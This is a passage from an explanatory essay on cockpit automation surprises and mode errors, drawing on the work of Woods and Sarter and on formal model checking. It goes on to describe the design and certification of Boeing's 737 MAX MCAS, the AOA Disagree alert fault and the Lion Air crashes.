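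The A320 also seemed to give pilots more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the aircraft's greater autonomy and more tightly linked systems might be the reason. Their experiment used only one aircraft type, so it cannot separate the effects of those properties from those of other differences between the A320 and the 737.

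### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together their surveys, simulator work and incident reports. They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

1. The automation acts without an instruction from the user immediately beforehand.
2. The user's mental model of how the automation works in different situations has gaps.
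3. The user gets weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

SAS 751 meets all three. ATR needed no command, the pilots did not know it existed, and its clearest cockpit sign was one short abbreviation replacing another. Air Inter 148 fits less well, because the autopilot was probably following a number the crew had just entered.

Woods and Sarter summarize the known cases well, but they did not count how often the same conditions arise without surprising anyone. A pilot may experience hundreds of uncommanded mode changes on ordinary flights. Without that count, nobody can say how much each condition raises the risk.

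A version change mainly affects the second condition, because it creates a gap in a mental model that was accurate the day before. The feedback may remain as weak as it was.

Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly detected their misunderstandings from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through an altitude, and seldom from the displays. By then there might be little time to recover. They thought the mode display had very low observability, meaning that pilots had to work hard to extract anything useful from it. They doubted that telling pilots to watch it more closely, or making small improvements to it, would help much. They wanted displays that showed what the automation was about to do, as the moving map already did for the horizontal route.

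A related problem is automation that compensates silently. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level for some time, and the crew may not know of the problem until the autopilot can no longer correct for it. The pilots then take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human colleague would probably have mentioned that keeping the aircraft level was getting harder. Woods and Sarter recognised that an alarm for every correction would be useless, and left open how a system should distinguish unusual effort from routine corrections.

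They also described why training had not closed the gaps. Airlines were shortening their courses while the automation grew more complicated, so many used instructors' time to teach a basic set of modes, the easiest material, and left pilots to learn the rest on scheduled flights. Different airlines chose different modes as basic, and the same kind of mode could have different names on different aircraft. Modes that an airline never used, such as ATR at SAS, were still in the aircraft and could come on.

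### "Performed as designed"

Woods and Sarter collected designers' responses to evidence of such problems. Designers said that the system had "performed as designed", that the pilots had behaved erratically, that certain people or countries had trouble with modern technology, or that the manufacturer had only supplied what its customers requested. La Burthe, speaking for Airbus in 1997, attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to clear misuse of the automation.

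The defence has strong factual support because neither system malfunctioned. ATR activated on the SAS flight under the conditions its designers had set, and the Nagoya autopilot followed its go-around logic. Manufacturers also can't design for every misunderstanding, and Woods and Sarter accepted that designers were constrained by cost, regulations and the need to stay compatible with earlier cockpits.

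They replied that the defence treats the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. A mode error requires both that the user loses track of the mode and that the system responds differently to the same input depending on that mode. Reviewers who already know the outcome tend to miss this, because they can see which indication mattered and cannot understand how the crew overlooked it.

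Analysts attributed about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps partly to human performance, and some managers concluded that they should remove people from the system or dictate their every action. Woods and Sarter took the figure as a reason to study how design, training and airline policy produce predictable errors. They did not want to shift the blame to designers, because they thought that would achieve no more than blaming pilots.

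Their position makes it harder to say who should fix what. If every accident has many contributors, each of them necessary, then designers, trainers and regulators can each point to another part of the system. Woods and Sarter saw this happening, with trainers asking for simpler designs and designers asking for better training.

### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Several researchers proposed a mathematical method for finding such mismatches before an aircraft flies. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, and the pair Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann treated both the automation and the user's understanding of it as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. Javaux's account of the conditions that pilots forget suggests modeling the user's understanding by starting from the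 real rules and deleting the conditions that are nearly always true.

The method starts the two machines in matching states and feeds both the same events. If the automation is in state *m* and the user's model is in state *u*, an event *e* moves the pair from (*m*, *u*) to (*f*(*m*, *e*), *g*(*u*, *e*)), where *f* holds the automation's rules and *g* the rules the user believes it follows. A program called a model checker then explores every sequence of events. Any sequence that ends in mismatched states is a potential surprise, and the program can print it.

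Suppose an invented autopilot has three modes. In CLIMB it climbs towards the selected altitude. It enters CAPTURE 1,000 feet below that altitude and begins to level off, and once level it is in HOLD. A pilot has learned these rules perfectly:

| Mode | 1,000 feet below the selected altitude | Reaches that altitude | Pilot selects a higher altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | CAPTURE | – | CLIMB |
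| CAPTURE | – | HOLD | CLIMB |
| HOLD | – | – | HOLD |

The pilot's table is the same as the autopilot's, so their modes can never differ. Only three of the nine possible pairs of modes can occur.

Now suppose the manufacturer changes one cell in the autopilot's table, while the pilot's table stays the same. In the new version, if the pilot selects a higher altitude during CAPTURE, the autopilot stays in CAPTURE and finishes levelling off at the old altitude first. The aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet and passes 9,000, so both the autopilot and the pilot's model go to CAPTURE. At 9,400 feet, a controller clears the crew to 12,000 and the pilot selects it. The pilot's model goes back to CLIMB but the autopilot stays in CAPTURE, so the two differ after only two events.

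The aircraft keeps climbing for the next few hundred feet, as the pilot expects. Its behaviour shows the difference only when it levels off at 10,000 feet, which is the late detection that Woods and Sarter described. The mode pair is now HOLD and CLIMB. The pilot could have found the problem earlier by checking the mode display at 9,400 feet, but only by looking for a change that had never been there before.

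Most flights would not reveal the difference, because the two versions behave identically if the new altitude comes before 9,000 feet or after the aircraft has levelled off. The model checker finds the difference because it tries every order of events.

The mismatch ends when either the maker restores the old rule or the pilot learns the new one, which means changing the same cell in the pilot's table.

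Users don't track every internal state of a machine, so Degani and Heymann grouped the states into the classes that a user has to tell apart for the task. They checked whether the user's model always indicated the right class, without requiring the two lists to be identical. The comparison could also reveal a mode change that the user could trigger without knowing it was available, or one that the user expected but the machine would not make.

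The method requires both the autopilot's table and the user's. A manufacturer can write the autopilot's table, although Javaux found this laborious. The user's table is an assumption, and the pilots who answered Mauro and colleagues evidently had different ones. A computer can prove that a surprise is possible for a given belief, but it cannot determine how many pilots hold that belief.

### Counting surprises on ordinary flights

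Later researchers tried to find out how often surprises happen and what causes them. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary pilot safety reports. Among 558 airline reports from 2012 that mentioned automation, they found 234 in which it had surprised the crew.

An unexpected mode change was the surprising event in only ten of the reports. This count may understate the role of mode changes, because Trippe and Mauro used the category only when the surprise was confined to the operation of the automation itself. If the aircraft then left its course or altitude, they classified the report by that deviation. In 149 reports, or 64%, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially without the crew noticing, and a mode change could have started any number of these events.

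As in the 1993 survey, the vertical path caused the most trouble, with 48 reports. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when air traffic controllers often change a crew's instructions, and only 13% came during cruise. Controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of these (66%) it was a human error in operating the automation. In 73 of those 140 cases the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in about another 28 they were dealing with an equipment problem. The remaining 39 or so errors, 18% of the 213 cases, had no outside trigger. The same data could therefore be used to argue that pilots cause most surprises or that they seldom cause them without an outside trigger.

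In the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew resolved the problem, 55% of crews used some level of automation and 45% flew manually. This is some evidence against the simple advice to switch everything off, although a voluntary database is weak evidence about events that ended badly or went unreported.

Unlike incident reports, a survey can estimate how often automation surprises occur. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation Surprise* (2017) and estimated that a pilot experienced about three a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. Less experienced pilots and those on long duty periods reported more surprises.

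Neither study separated surprises by whether the system had changed. Trippe and Mauro reasoned that a surprised pilot must have either wrong information or a wrong mental model. A mental model can be wrong because it was never right or because it is out of date. They categorized events by source (pilot, environment or equipment) and had no category for a new software version. The counts are good evidence that surprises are common on an unchanged aircraft, but they can tell us almost nothing about how many more an update causes.

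### Does "mode confusion" explain an accident?

Researchers did not use terms consistently. Trippe and Mauro noted that "lack of mode awareness", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" had all been used for one class of problems. Olson, in a study published by the US Air Force's Air University, listed mode confusion and automation surprises as separate drawbacks of cockpit automation.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more broadly to terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness", which they thought replaced one label with another and were almost impossible to prove wrong. An investigator who concludes that a crew lost awareness because they missed something, and that they missed it because they had lost awareness, is reasoning in a circle. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that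 situation awareness was measurable, had experimental support and could predict performance.

"Mode confusion" is open to the same complaint when it is only a judgment made after the fact. On Air Inter 148, the recorders could show the mode and the descent rate but not what the pilots believed. The claim that they were confused about the mode infers a belief from the outcome, and the French investigators did not treat that inference as settled. The term means more in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, because the researchers knew which mode was active and which one the pilots expected, and could measure how long the difference went unnoticed.

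The dispute over terms reflected a dispute about causes. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a field survey to compare two accounts. The first holds that an individual pilot fails to monitor or understand the automation correctly, so the remedy is to improve the pilot. The second holds that the crew and the equipment together make sense of an ambiguous situation as it develops, and that surprise is a normal part of this process. The survey data fitted the second account well. De Boer and Hurts likewise attributed surprises to complicated systems and interfaces rather than to errors of thought. But both conclusions rely on pilots' memories and reports of their own thinking, and pilots cannot report misunderstandings they never discovered.

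The three accidents suggest that "mode confusion" is too broad a term to be much use by itself. In the SAS accident, the pilots did not know that the mode existed. At Strasbourg, they were probably wrong about which of two familiar modes was active. At Nagoya, the captain had pointed out that the first officer had triggered the go-around lever, so the crew knew about the mode but did not understand how the autopilot would move the tailplane while they pushed against it. A better display might have helped at Strasbourg, but it would have done less at Nagoya, where the direct remedy was to change the autopilot's logic.

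A software update that changes what a mode does puts users in a position close to that of the Nagoya crew. The mode keeps its name and the display shows it accurately, so users read the mode correctly but still expect its old behavior.

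## How MCAS was designed and left out of the pilots' manual, 2011–2017

Boeing wrote MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like the 737 that pilots already flew. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the software move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far as before to push the nose down. About three hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who granted the request did not know about the redesign.

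Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. It is based on an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The staff judge Boeing severely, and the emails and test records they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions about motive, some of which Boeing disputes. The MCAS chapter starts on page 85 and the pilot training chapter on page 138.

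### Larger engines on a low aircraft

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient A320. Boeing believed it did not have time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to fit new engines to the 737 Next Generation (NG), the version then in production. The new engines burned less fuel but were larger. The 737 sits close to the ground because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 29 on the Boeing 757, so the larger engines would not fit in the same place.

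Boeing mounted the MAX's new engines further forward and higher up. As a result, they tended to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing produces more lift as this angle grows, until the air can no longer flow smoothly over it and the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer has to fly it through a wind-up turn, a tightening turn at a high angle of attack, and the force on the control column must change smoothly throughout. Test pilots on the MAX felt the column's resistance slacken as they pulled back. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings to smooth out the effect, then turned to software when the vanes did not solve the problem.

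In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe MCAS as designed to mimic the column pressure and pitching behaviour of the older 737 NG. Boeing has denied that it was an anti-stall system and says it was meant to improve handling. Under either description, it was meant to keep pilots from noticing a physical difference between the two variants. If it worked, a pilot's mental model of the older aircraft would be accurate for the new one, and the airline would have little to teach.

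### How MCAS pushed the nose down

MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. They also trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the angle of the whole stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. A stabiliser that is far out of position can overpower the elevators, however hard the pilot pulls.

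MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing.) If the angle of attack then went above a set value, MCAS turned the stabiliser to bring the nose down without a pilot's command. No light or message in the cockpit showed that it was acting.

MCAS measured the aircraft's angle of attack with a small vane on the side of the nose. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. Such sensors are exposed and easily damaged. The House committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or ground equipment had damaged them on US aircraft.

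When the angle really was high, lowering the nose brought the reading down, and MCAS had done its job. When a sensor was stuck on a high reading, nothing the aircraft did could change it, and the following cycle could repeat:

1. MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down.
2. The pilot feels the nose drop and presses the trim switch under the thumb. This interrupts MCAS and moves the stabiliser back.
3. The pilot releases the switch. The reading is still high, so MCAS starts again.

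The danger depends on how much of each movement the pilot reverses. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses *r* degrees, the stabiliser is *n* × (2.5 − *r*) degrees out of position after *n* rounds. A pilot who reverses all 2.5 degrees can go on indefinitely, but reversing only 2 degrees leaves the stabiliser 2 degrees out of position after four rounds, even though each correction felt nearly complete. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two activations with no correction between them made the column too heavy to move.

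Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. It compared at least two sensors, and a pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the column.

### The redesign of March 2016

The first MAX version was also limited. It activated only at high speed, when the angle of attack and the G-force (the heaviness people feel in a steep turn) were both high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In ordinary flight, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor alone would not have set it off.

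Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. Boeing removed the G-force condition, because a slow aircraft can stall without a steep turn, and made MCAS move the stabiliser further, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air.

| | Before March 2016 | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High only | Low as well |
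| Trigger | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack, at normal G-force |
| Largest stabiliser movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One at a time | One at a time |

Each change had an engineering reason, but together they removed the main protections against a bad sensor. One faulty vane could set off a large nose-down movement minutes after take-off, once the crew had retracted the flaps.

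Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, authorised the redesign. He told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Some of his colleagues knew, and had asked about both. In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre, and an engineer asked for a review. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee wrote that he saw no safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

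Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that the software needed no redesign for false readings. According to the minutes, they reasoned that other systems, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, would also be reacting to the failure, and that MCAS was small in comparison. But the extra warnings would also give a crew more to work out at once.

### Habits that no longer worked

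Pilots of any 737 can move the stabiliser with thumb switches or by turning a wheel beside their seats. The flight control computer can also move it for the autopilot, or for the speed trim system, which adjusts the trim as speed changes while a pilot flies by hand. On the MAX, the computer could also move it for MCAS. All these automatic systems use an electric motor. If the motor runs when it should not, which pilots call a runaway, the stabiliser can drive the aircraft into a dive or a stall.

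On older 737s, a switch under the cockpit floor stopped the trim motor if the pilot moved the column against the direction of the trim. If the trim pushed the nose down, a pilot would naturally pull back, and this also stopped the motor.

MCAS could not work with the floor switch active, because a pilot in a wind-up turn is already pulling back when MCAS has to push the nose down. Barshi and colleagues explain that the MAX therefore disabled the switch whenever MCAS was acting.

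Boeing also changed the two cutout switches on the panel between the pilots. On the NG, one of them turned off the automatic trim and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, the switches turned off both together. A pilot who used them to stop MCAS had to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, which is hard to turn when the aircraft is fast and badly out of trim.

| What the pilot does when the nose trims down | Older 737 | MAX, with MCAS acting |
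|---|---|---|
| Pulls back on the column | The motor stops | The motor keeps running |
| Presses the thumb switch | The stabiliser moves back | The stabiliser moves back, but MCAS can start again |
| Turns off automatic trim alone | The thumb switches still work | Not possible |
| Turns off all electric trim | Only the hand wheel is left | Only the hand wheel is left |

The second column does not fully describe the MAX either, because pulling back still stopped the trim if the autopilot was causing it. Barshi and colleagues point out that the aircraft would therefore seem unpredictable to a pilot who could not tell which system was moving the stabiliser, although its designers could predict exactly what it would do. They class the problem as a mode error. It is unusual because pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have suspected that they were in the wrong mode.

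Barshi's co-authors include Asaf Degani, who had helped develop the method of comparing an automated system's rules with the user's beliefs about them. They argue that making this comparison during design would have exposed the conflict, and that a clear mode display, an alert or better training could then have dealt with it. They did their analysis after the crashes, when they knew where to look. The floor switch still suits the method, because a pilot's table and the computer's table would differ in a single entry.

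### The cost of simulator training

Boeing had promised airlines that NG pilots could move to the MAX without simulator sessions, which meant differences training no higher than Level B.

In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if, for any reason, the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also cover the direct cost above ten hours. On an order of 100 aircraft, the first commitment alone could have cost Boeing $100 million.

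The goal also affected the design. Teal told the House committee that Level B training was a "design objective" of the programme. In a May 2013 email to senior colleagues, he listed 14 open issues, including the need to keep differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B. One of his concerns was a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary. The email refers to this side effect and not to anything pilots would need to know about MCAS, although the committee reads it as evidence that Boeing worried about MCAS itself.

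The goal also discouraged other safety features. The committee cites a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates speed from other data and lets pilots check a suspect sensor. Boeing left it off the MAX, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, more than two years before the FAA decided. In February 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because too few simulators existed. FAA staff still thought that year that several MAX systems, not including MCAS, would require simulator training. The FAA eventually approved a computer course instead, which it estimated would take about two hours.

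Forkner kept defending this outcome after certification. In June 2017 he talked an airline out of the simulator sessions it had wanted for its MAX pilots. He later wrote in a message that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

The money gave Boeing a strong reason to keep the list of differences short, but that does not prove that anyone had the Southwest contract in mind when discussing MCAS. The records of those discussions are better evidence of what people were considering.

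### "An addition to Speed Trim"

Boeing's early plans for the MAX cockpit included a light for MCAS, shown in a drawing in a design memo of 8 November 2012. The light would have come on if MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have warned a crew that MCAS was acting on a bad reading, but every MAX pilot would have known from it that MCAS existed. Boeing dropped the light, and an executive later testified that the existing failure light for the speed trim system covered the same function.

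In the spring of 2013, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the new software. According to a record in Boeing's compliance database, the problem was cost, because every new "buzzword" meant changes to manuals, training and maintenance documents. The record included a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS and treating the function as "revised speed trim". In an email of 7 June summarising the outcome, one employee warned that "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function" there might be more certification and training work. The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

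The group presented the plan to one of Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The representative agreed.

The description was technically accurate, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. Boeing also continued to use the name MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, the company said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and that no senior managers attended the 2013 meeting.

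The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel of aviation regulators that the FAA commissioned, found that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to separate groups. The panel thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document that sets out an unusual certification question. Such a paper would probably have identified the risk that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. The FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

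### Two approvals on 30 March 2016

Boeing made its two most important decisions about MCAS on the same morning. According to the House committee, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX programme's general manager, approved the redesign at about 8:00 a.m.

At 11:16 a.m. Forkner emailed an FAA official in Seattle and asked to remove MCAS from training material and from the flight crew operations manual, pilots' main reference book. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only "WAY outside" the normal range of flight. This had been a fair description of the high-speed version, but MCAS could now act at low speed and normal G-force.

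The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it either, and was unable to interview him. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought someone should have told him, but neither was certain anyone had. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

The evidence could be explained by carelessness as well as by concealment, which the timing suggests. If Forkner had not heard about the redesign, he described the old version in good faith and nobody corrected him. In that case, the failure was that Boeing could change a system without telling the people who decided what pilots should learn about it.

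In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences between the NG and the MAX. Boeing later defended the omission in the terms the FAA uses for leaving a difference out of training, arguing that the MCAS differences "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

The FAA's engineers had little chance to catch the problem. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too between December 2016 and January 2017. According to the JATR, the certification plans were not updated to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing says it told regulators about the extension many times and that FAA staff saw it during flight tests. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

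By then, different people had learned very different things about MCAS:

| Audience | What Boeing had told them | What this left out |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification staff | The name, the purpose and, according to Boeing, the extension to low speeds | According to the JATR, key details in the certification documents, such as sensor inputs and limits |
| The FAA official who approved the manual | That MCAS worked only far outside normal flight | The redesign |
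| Southwest Airlines | In a 2014 presentation, that MCAS could trim the nose down by itself near a stall | The redesign, which came two years later |
| Nearly all MAX pilots | Nothing | The existence of MCAS |

MCAS was therefore disclosed to some people, but not to the pilots. Southwest's case resembles that of SAS, which had a description of an automatic thrust function that its pilots had never heard of.

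### Four seconds or ten

To decide how much protection MCAS needed, Boeing had to judge how bad a false activation would be. The FAA's categories are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and "catastrophic" usually means the loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths. No single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had rated a false activation as catastrophic.

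The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA assumes in its guidance that a pilot will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing applied this assumption to MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the four-second figure helped put the failure in the "major" category.

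Boeing had evidence against the assumption from the start. In autumn 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a simulated wind-up turn. One, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, recognised and stopped it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and judged the outcome catastrophic because the crew could no longer stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

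In an email of 1 November 2012, the engineer who reported these results asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would respond quickly enough for a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and raise the rating to "catastrophic". The pilot who had reacted faster replied that the question needed more analysis.

From July 2015 to June 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document on the requirements for MCAS, writing in each that a typical reaction took about four seconds and that a slow one would be catastrophic. Boeing could find no record of having sent any version to the FAA, though no rule specifically required it to. Teal and Leverkuhn told the House committee that they had not known about the ten-second result.

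One slow response proves little about how often pilots are slow. But the safety assessment required an estimate of how many pilots would take too long, which can't be worked out from an average of four seconds. If only one pilot in a hundred were that slow, a test of two pilots would include a slow one about 2% of the time. Two test pilots are not a random sample, but they were probably better prepared than an airline crew, so the slow response should have prompted a larger test. Aviation Week reports that Boeing also did not repeat its safety assessments after the redesign.

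The "hazardous" rating in the internal document also relied on "pilot training to recognize the runaway", which may have meant the ordinary runaway training that every 737 pilot receives. However, the question in the 2012 email was about pilots who knew about MCAS, and Boeing later withheld that information from pilots.

### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because a false activation could do harm only by moving the stabiliser, and pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved when it should not. They would trim the nose back up and then use the cutout switches, which would work whether the fault was in MCAS, the autopilot or the wiring. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that the company wanted manuals to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft and to leave out details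 that would not help them.

This argument is reasonable and had official support. Aviation Week notes that Boeing's assumption about reaction times followed accepted FAA standards. An FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no failure to comply with FAA rules. The procedure also worked on the flight before that crash, when a Lion Air crew used the cutout switches to stop MCAS, although an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had to suggest it.

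The procedure's weakness is that it helps only a crew that realises it has a runaway stabiliser. A typical runaway drives the stabiliser steadily towards its limit. MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot pressed the thumb switch, so each correction would seem to have solved the problem. A moving trim wheel was not alarming in itself, because the speed trim system also turns it in normal flight. Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

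Other warnings made a false MCAS activation harder to recognize. The sensor that triggered MCAS also fed the stick shaker and the calculations of airspeed and altitude, so one bad reading could set off several alarms with no obvious connection to the trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had considered a false MCAS activation but had never tested it together with the other alerts that a sensor failure would cause. Pilots in Boeing's simulator therefore didn't have to decide which of several problems to deal with first, as a pilot with a failed sensor would.

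Boeing had followed the four-second standard, but the JATR found no studies that justified it. The review also noted that pilots in real accidents often take much longer to recognise a fault.

Muilenburg's explanation does not match the 2013 records, which mention cost, certification and training but not overloading pilots. Boeing may have had all of these reasons. The House committee writes that it is difficult to know whether the omission was deliberate deception or poor judgment.

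### A warning that most aircraft did not have

The AOA (angle of attack) Disagree alert could have pointed more directly to the faulty sensor. It appears on the pilots' flight display when the two sensors' readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on the NG since 2006, and Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX too.

In early 2015 Boeing's software supplier, Rockwell Collins, delivered versions in which the AOA Disagree alert worked on every aircraft. In May, Boeing noticed that the alert could appear at the same time as a flag marking the sensor data as invalid, which made the alert meaningless. Collins fixed this in July by making the software show the alert only when another display, the AOA indicator, was on the screen. As a result, the alert stopped working on aircraft that didn't show the indicator.

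The indicator was optional, so the fix turned the alert off on every MAX whose airline had not bought the indicator, more than 80% of those delivered before the first crash. Boeing tested the fix, confirmed that the flag problem was gone, and closed the report. Nobody seems to have checked whether the alert still worked on aircraft without the indicator.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. After an internal review, the company decided that the fault did not affect safety and could wait for a software update planned for 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. In October one employee argued that pilots should receive a bulletin telling them what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines, reasoning that the fault was not a safety issue and crews had no procedure to follow. Boeing drafted the notice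 but never sent it.

Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a manual that still described the alert as working. By November, the alert did not work on around 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft delivered. Pilots who had moved from the NG to one of these aircraft had lost a warning, but their new manual still described it. The change was accidental at first, but after learning of it, Boeing chose not to tell the pilots.

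Boeing and the FAA both say the alert was not critical to safety. The FAA's acting head nevertheless told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the design the agency had approved. Muilenburg admitted in 2019 that Boeing had made a mistake.

A working alert might not have saved a crew by itself. It would have taken at least ten seconds to appear, in a cockpit already full of warnings, and it did not call for any particular action. It may have been more useful on the ground, where a report that the two sensors disagreed could have led mechanics to the faulty one before the next flight.

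## Two crashes and a partial disclosure, October 2018 to March 2019

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar with a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, but the crew stopped it and landed in Jakarta. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed. Over the next four months, Boeing and the FAA told pilots what the fault looked like and then that MCAS existed. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew whose airline had received that information also lost control and crashed.

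### The flight from Denpasar

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, begins with the crew that survived. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and did not stop. He compared his display with the standby instruments, decided his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

Each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabiliser moved nose-down again, and after three of these movements he said the column was too heavy to hold. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, the captain turned off the electric trim using the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the movement returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with the stick shaker still running.

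The captain had solved the problem without knowing its cause. He wrote in a safety report that the speed trim system had been running the wrong way, probably because the two airspeed readings differed. This was a reasonable guess, since he had never heard of MCAS.

According to FlightGlobal, the captain entered three faults in the maintenance log but left out the runaway stabiliser, the use of the cutout switches and the stick shaker, which he took for a symptom of the three faults he logged. The crew had also put the switches back to normal after landing, so the mechanics couldn't see that they had been used. If the captain had known about MCAS, he could have named it in the log, but he might still have left it out, because he also omitted the runaway stabiliser, a fault that every 737 pilot knows by name.

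### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning. KNKT timed what followed to the second. These times run from the first officer's call of "rotate", when the captain began to raise the nose:

- **0:02:** The captain's stick shaker started.
- **0:11:** The first officer reported that the two airspeeds disagreed. He asked what the problem was and whether the captain meant to return. The captain did not answer.
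- **0:39:** The first officer reported that the altitudes disagreed too. The captain's display showed 340 feet and his own showed 570.
- **1:04:** The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps that pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not respond.
- **1:41:** The captain asked the first officer to take control, and he replied "standby".
- **2:00:** The flaps finished retracting. Automatic trim moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds.
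- **2:08:** The captain called for the flaps again.

The aircraft lost about 600 feet before the captain's trimming and the flaps took effect. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so it stayed off for more than two and a half minutes. The stabiliser still moved nose-down by itself several times, but most of these movements lasted only a second or two and could be taken for speed trim.

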